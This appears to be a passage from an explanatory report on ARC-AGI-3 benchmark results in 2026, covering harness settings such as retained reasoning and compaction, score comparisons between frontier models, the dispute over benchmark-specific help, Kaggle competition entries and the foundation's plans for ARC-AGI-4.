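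The 25-point gain is unlikely to be luck. When Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on the same games, the average had a margin of error of 3.5 points, or about 8 points for a single run. It is less clear which setting caused the gain. OpenAI described retained reasoning as the first improvement and compaction as a further one, but published only their combined effect. It also let the history grow to 175,000 tokens, rather than 175,000 characters, before summarising it. OpenAI considers these limits nearly equal because almost all the text consists of grids in which each character takes about one token.

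News coverage presented the result as a contest with Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored five days earlier. Sol played the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 played the hidden games in the foundation's harness, so the scores don't establish which model plays better.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

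In September, the foundation ran its own comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra had both retained reasoning and compaction, while the Standard harness carried forward only its replies. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort in each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Provider Adapter: score | Cost | Difference in points |
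|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's experiment because the foundation has no stake in Astra's success and nobody could have prepared the model for the particular games. The Provider Adapter outperformed the Standard harness at every setting, and its six runs together cost about half as much as the Standard harness's six.

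Reasoning effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and has to redo the work on the next one, so a larger reasoning allowance helps it more. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, which accumulates over a game even when the allowance is small.

The results with reasoning set to "none" fit this explanation less well. A model that does no private reasoning has none to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. If the setting switches private reasoning off, the gain must have come mainly from compaction or another difference in how the two harnesses handle the history.

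In the Standard harness, the model also did twice as well with no reasoning as at the low reasoning setting. This is possibly because, with no reasoning, it thinks in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, it may do the same thinking in private, where the harness doesn't keep it. The foundation has not tested this explanation.

Astra's higher score was reported more widely. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports, including one by Constantin's own publication, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played in different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

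The headline on Constantin's article overstates the opposite case. The same kind of memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games only to 38.3%, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% probably reflects a better model. The Provider Adapter also contains no knowledge of the games and retained only Astra's own observations and conclusions.

### The dispute over what counts as help

Since March, the foundation had argued that a score from a harness with built-in strategies partly measures the person who wrote them, and that a general intelligence shouldn't need such help. It has built an extreme example of such a harness itself, putting in as much human knowledge as it could. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists this "Human Intelligence Harness" with a score of 95.3% on the public games.

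The foundation also wanted every model to play under the same conditions and to decide for itself what to write down, which is arguably part of intelligence. Opus 5 and Astra later scored far higher than the launch models in this plain set-up, which supports the foundation's position.

OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. Discarding a model's earlier reasoning is also a design choice, and it tests a version of the model that ChatGPT and Codex users never encounter. Doing this to every model still affects them unequally, because some depend on their earlier reasoning more than others. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with tests that use the settings of real products.

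This argument is strong for retained reasoning but would be dangerous as a general rule. If each company could choose its own settings, it could develop a supposedly general feature with the benchmark in mind. OpenAI also benefits from settings that make its models look best.

The two sides were closer than one would expect from the competing scores. The Decoder reported that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He thought models might not be on equal terms when providers use different settings, but found this tolerable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

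Chollet's distinction depends on where the extra information comes from. Retained reasoning gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, while a game-specific prompt gives it someone else's. By this test, OpenAI's two settings are acceptable, but Arcgentica's prompts are not.

PRO-LONG falls somewhere in between. Its log is a general technique that Fox and colleagues also used for NetHack, a long dungeon game with quite different rules. Over five successive attempts, the log raised GPT-5.6's average best result on a measure of progress from 13.5% to 24.5%. But its instructions for ARC-AGI-3 describe the benchmark's format, which Chollet's rule excludes.

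The foundation decided in September to report scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and its leaderboard now lists both with labels. The Standard score compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it. Harnesses with benchmark-specific strategies remain on the separate community leaderboard.

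### What the later gains imply for March

The foundation published only Standard-type scores in March. Nobody appears to have rerun any of the four launch models on the official games with retained reasoning and compaction as the only changes. The closest substitutes are the experiments that gave two of them a completely different harness on the public games:

| Launch model | Harness | Main additions | Public score |
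|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | PRO-LONG | Code tools, complete searchable log | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arcgentica | Several cooperating copies, shared memory | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke's coding agent without the log | Code tools, own notes | 21–27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Continual Harness | Code tools, memory, reusable programs, self-revision | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | Code tools, memory | 8.3% |

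The Gemini results come from a research group. *Continual Harness*, by the group's blogger, sethkarten, describes one run of each harness. The Continual Harness shows the model each frame as both text and a picture, and lets it save working routines as small programs and reuse them. At intervals, a model called in a separate request rereads the raw record of play and corrects the saved notes, programs and instructions.

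Gemini finished 64 levels this way, averaging 1.48 times the human number of actions, well within the official limit of five times the baseline. In Hermes, a more general agent program, it finished 70 levels but averaged 15.3 times the human number, and so earned less than half the score. Despite its near-zero result in March, Gemini could therefore learn a good number of these games with enough support, sometimes efficiently.

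But code tools and memory don't guarantee a high score. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, another general agent program, to play the public games with both, and sethkarten noted that Opus 4.7 scored only 5.2% using it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of memory, and the later gains from memory settings can't simply be applied to the March scores. Sol's score rose by a factor of 2.9, which would take Gemini from 0.37% to about 1.1%. Astra's improvement ranged from a factor of 1.6 at maximum effort to 5.6 at low effort, which would put Gemini between 0.6% and 2.1%. But multiplying makes little sense for scores so close to zero. If a model scores zero on a game because it keeps forgetting what it has learned, better memory could raise that score to any level. Adding Sol's 25-point gain to Gemini's score would be just as arbitrary, since Sol was already finishing many more levels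 before the change.

The launch models would probably have benefited less. Their scores imply that they got stuck on the first level of most games, where there is less history to lose. If the human baseline for a level is eight actions or fewer, the official limit stops a model after at most 40 moves, before the 175,000-character history would have filled up. Compaction could not have helped on such a level, although retained reasoning could have helped from the second move onwards. Retaining reasoning also doesn't help if the model's theory is false, as when Opus 4.7 carried its mistaken idea about clicking into the second level of ka59.

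The handicap may also have differed among the four models. The Decoder described a disagreement about whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If that was also true in March, GPT-5.4 would have had more to gain than Opus from a change of settings.

Retained reasoning and compaction alone would probably have left Opus below the 21–27% that Duke's coding agent scored on the public games without the log. That agent kept recent turns in view and could save notes, but it also had code tools and advice about the format, which the two settings would not have provided. It is impossible to tell how far above 1% Opus would have scored without a rerun, and there is no comparable experiment for GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20.

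## What later models scored on the same games

In March, the best score on the 55 semi-private games was 0.37%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% on the same games in the Standard harness, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in the Provider Adapter harness, which gives a model more memory.

### Official scores from May to November

The table shows how the leading models did. A dash means that the foundation does not appear to have published a score.

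| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, High (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
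| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher score for each of these models but doesn't name the harness. Its 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score.

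The Standard scores are the better comparison with March, although the set-up was not exactly the same. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* ("SOTA" means state of the art) reports that ARC Prize updated the system prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models behaved differently from other models under the original wording. That wording may have affected the March scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It can't explain much of the later rise, because Claude models, which didn't have this problem, improved just as much.

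Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. The Decoder reported that it also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its High reasoning setting. It might have scored somewhat higher with more reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra later gained about eight points in the Standard harness between High and maximum. The increase in the record may also have been less sudden than it looks. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%, though ARC Prize's list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

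Of the autumn models, Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower without the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points lower and Fable 5.2 17 points lower. This supports OpenAI's argument that discarding a model's reasoning handicaps some models more than others. Fable 5.2 may have lost less because it writes better notes in its replies, but nobody appears to have tested that. With the Provider Adapter, the last four models in the table are within three points of one another, so the games are hardly useful for comparing them any more.

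Many other models still did badly. In mid-October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch, and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% nine days after the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%.

A model's score on the older test, ARC-AGI-2, gives some indication of how well it will do on the games. In the foundation's results from June to November, every model that scored above 11% on the games had scored at least 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Among models below 83.9%, the best score on the games was 10.05%, by xAI's Grok 4.7. Three of the launch models had scored between 69% and 77% on ARC-AGI-2, so their failure on the games fits the later pattern. But GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% on the games despite scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

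### Small systems built for the competition

The foundation's prize competition runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests. Each entry plays hidden games with limited hardware and time. It has no internet access, so it can't use a commercial model.

StochasticGoose, the small neural network that won the 2025 trial with 12.58%, played only three hidden games. ARC Prize described a recording of the game vc33 in which the network made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

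By the middle of 2026, the leading entries used language models instead. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize, for the best open-source entries up to 30 June, to three of them. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, came first with The Duck, in which a fairly small open model plays by writing and running Python code. The model can view the board as a picture, as text or in enlarged sections. The Duck's harness deletes the oldest messages when the history grows too long. Tufa Labs found that the model played better when it improvised than when it used tools the company had made by hand.

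The second and third entries, Reki and forge, show an open model pictures of recent frames and ask it for its next moves in a fixed format. Reki also has a rule that stops it from clicking on a type of object that has never responded on that level. The developer of forge built a system for generating several candidate moves and choosing between them, but the best run had that system switched off. The same developer found that results on the public games predicted results on the hidden ones poorly.

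Tufa Labs also won the final ARC-AGI-3 contest, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. A competitor called Fields Model came second. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how another highly ranked agent works. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which entrants can see during the contest. Kaggle decides its contests on a separate private leaderboard, so this score isn't necessarily better than Tufa Labs' 72.56%.

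The agent uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It guesses a rule of the game, makes a short series of moves to test the guess and records the outcome in files. These files contain the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. They remain when the context window fills up, so the agent doesn't have to repeat failed experiments. It learns about a game only through these files and its context window, without retraining the model.

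Much of the work went into running such a model on a single graphics card. Its 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, far more than the card can hold. Frieder's system removes some of the model's specialised parts and stores the remaining ones at three bits per parameter, then uses further training to repair some of the damage. A smaller model speeds up the writing by guessing the next words in advance. In one submission, after six of the nine hours allowed for play, the system switched to a version of the model trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

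Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The agent tests guesses and keeps notes, much as the Duke team's harness did for larger models, which suggests the approach also works with a much cheaper model.

Tufa Labs' 72.56% can't be compared directly with the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored in the Standard harness. The competition uses different hidden games, and nobody outside the foundation knows whether they are equally hard. The competitors also prepared their software for this benchmark and could let the model run code, both of which the official test tries to exclude. They could also try many times. Faisal reports 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, or about 12 per team, whereas the foundation's policy is to run each commercial model once. But competitors had only one graphics card and nine hours, while Astra's Standard runs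 cost between $26,000 and $50,000. StochasticGoose's 12.58% is even harder to compare, because it comes from three games and an early version of the scoring.

### What people expected in March

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 with a slogan about the very large gap between humans and AI. A little over five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

After the 2025 trial, the foundation wrote that counting actions revealed "a clear divide between human-level and AI-level performance". It expected the divide to remain even after AI systems could finish the games, because they would need many more moves to explore. In September 2026, ARC Prize acknowledged that frontier models had not behaved this way. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

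This is a strong result because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. Astra would probably also have beaten the stricter March baseline on most levels, which was only about 10% lower on the public games.

Astra needed less experience of the game than people did, which is what the foundation set out to measure. That doesn't mean it learns twice as fast as a person in every sense, because a player can save moves by planning for longer, and Astra, unlike the human testers, was under no time pressure.

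The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. Gemini 3.1 Pro's play in the Continual Harness also roughly fits this pattern. Efficiency still separates people from programs that search blindly, such as StochasticGoose.

Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026: Why Frontier Models Still Don't Generalize*, published around the time of the launch, argued that the best results on the ARC tests came from software that repeatedly refines an answer, from program-writing methods and from letting models reason more, rather than from the underlying models alone. The foundation had also long maintained that larger versions of existing models would not be enough for AGI.

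The Standard scores count against the strong version of this claim, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% without tools, refinement software or advice about the games. But it is impossible to tell whether scaling caused the improvement, because the companies haven't disclosed how much of it came from larger models, longer training or new methods. Frieder's agent shows that a model small enough to run on one card can do well with the right software, so making models larger was not the only way to raise scores.

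### Why scores rose so quickly

Most of the rise in Standard harness scores came from better models. The best Standard score rose by about 80 points between the launch and November, while models still had to rely on what they wrote in their replies. The Decoder reported that the foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before.

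GPT-6 Astra did something similar. In the game s5i5, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In wa30, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Astra's notes reduced its observations to short rules, whereas GPT-5.5 had often identified the right details in the spring recordings without doing so.

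Astra also built its models of the games step by step when the foundation let it write code and play with PRO-LONG, the Duke team's searchable log. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and one for patrolling guards. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

Judging by the gaps between the two harnesses, better memory explains most of the remaining distance to 100%. But the two causes can't be separated exactly, because memory helps little if a model has learned nothing worth remembering.

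Training on similar games may also have helped. Developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March, and Chollet and colleagues believed that models taking the two earlier tests had trained on large numbers of ARC-style tasks. GPT-6 Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its score on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis was 61, the same as that of the model it replaced, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. One would expect this pattern if the model had been trained for this kind of test.

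It would also be expected if OpenAI had improved a particular ability, such as keeping track of a long task. TNW reported a clear gain on long office projects but a decline in reasoning over long texts. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored less than 3%, which is weak evidence that practice on artificial games isn't enough, since Anthropic could have given it the same practice but may have chosen not to. The companies would have to publish their training data to settle the question.

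Leakage of the hidden games would be more damaging, because models score much higher on games they know in advance. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, gave a smaller model the notes a stronger one had written while playing the public games, and the smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort. Providers promise not to retain the data, but outsiders can't check whether they keep that promise.

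Leakage is still unlikely to be the main cause. A model that had memorised the solutions would gain little from its earlier reasoning, since it could recognise the level on the screen and make the next move. Yet at low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored about 80 points lower without the Provider Adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by half. The competition entries also ran offline on games that the foundation keeps for the contest, and the winner scored 72.56%. So high scores are possible without having seen the games, even with far less computing power than the commercial models had.

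### A full score and the next benchmark

TNW reported that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an era of AGI. The foundation disagreed, although it called the results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It noted that it had said at launch a full score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The foundation's reasons are that the games have fixed rules and that every level has a set goal and an end, whereas much of ordinary life has no set goal or end. A player that masters such games quickly has shown only one of the abilities that a general intelligence would need. It is therefore consistent to treat a low score as evidence against general intelligence without treating a high score as evidence for it, but this means the benchmark could never have confirmed the arrival of AGI.

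Game scores are capped, so they can also measure little further improvement in the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, for example, doesn't show how much better it plays than its predecessor.

In September, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. By December, according to Faisal, it was developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027, to test what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

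The foundation believes that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through formally stated open problems. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. It thinks both show abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. It is debatable whether these proofs lack invention, since mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis with the ideas they had. To measure an invention gap, the foundation will have to define what counts as a new idea and find tasks that ordinary people can still do and AI can't.
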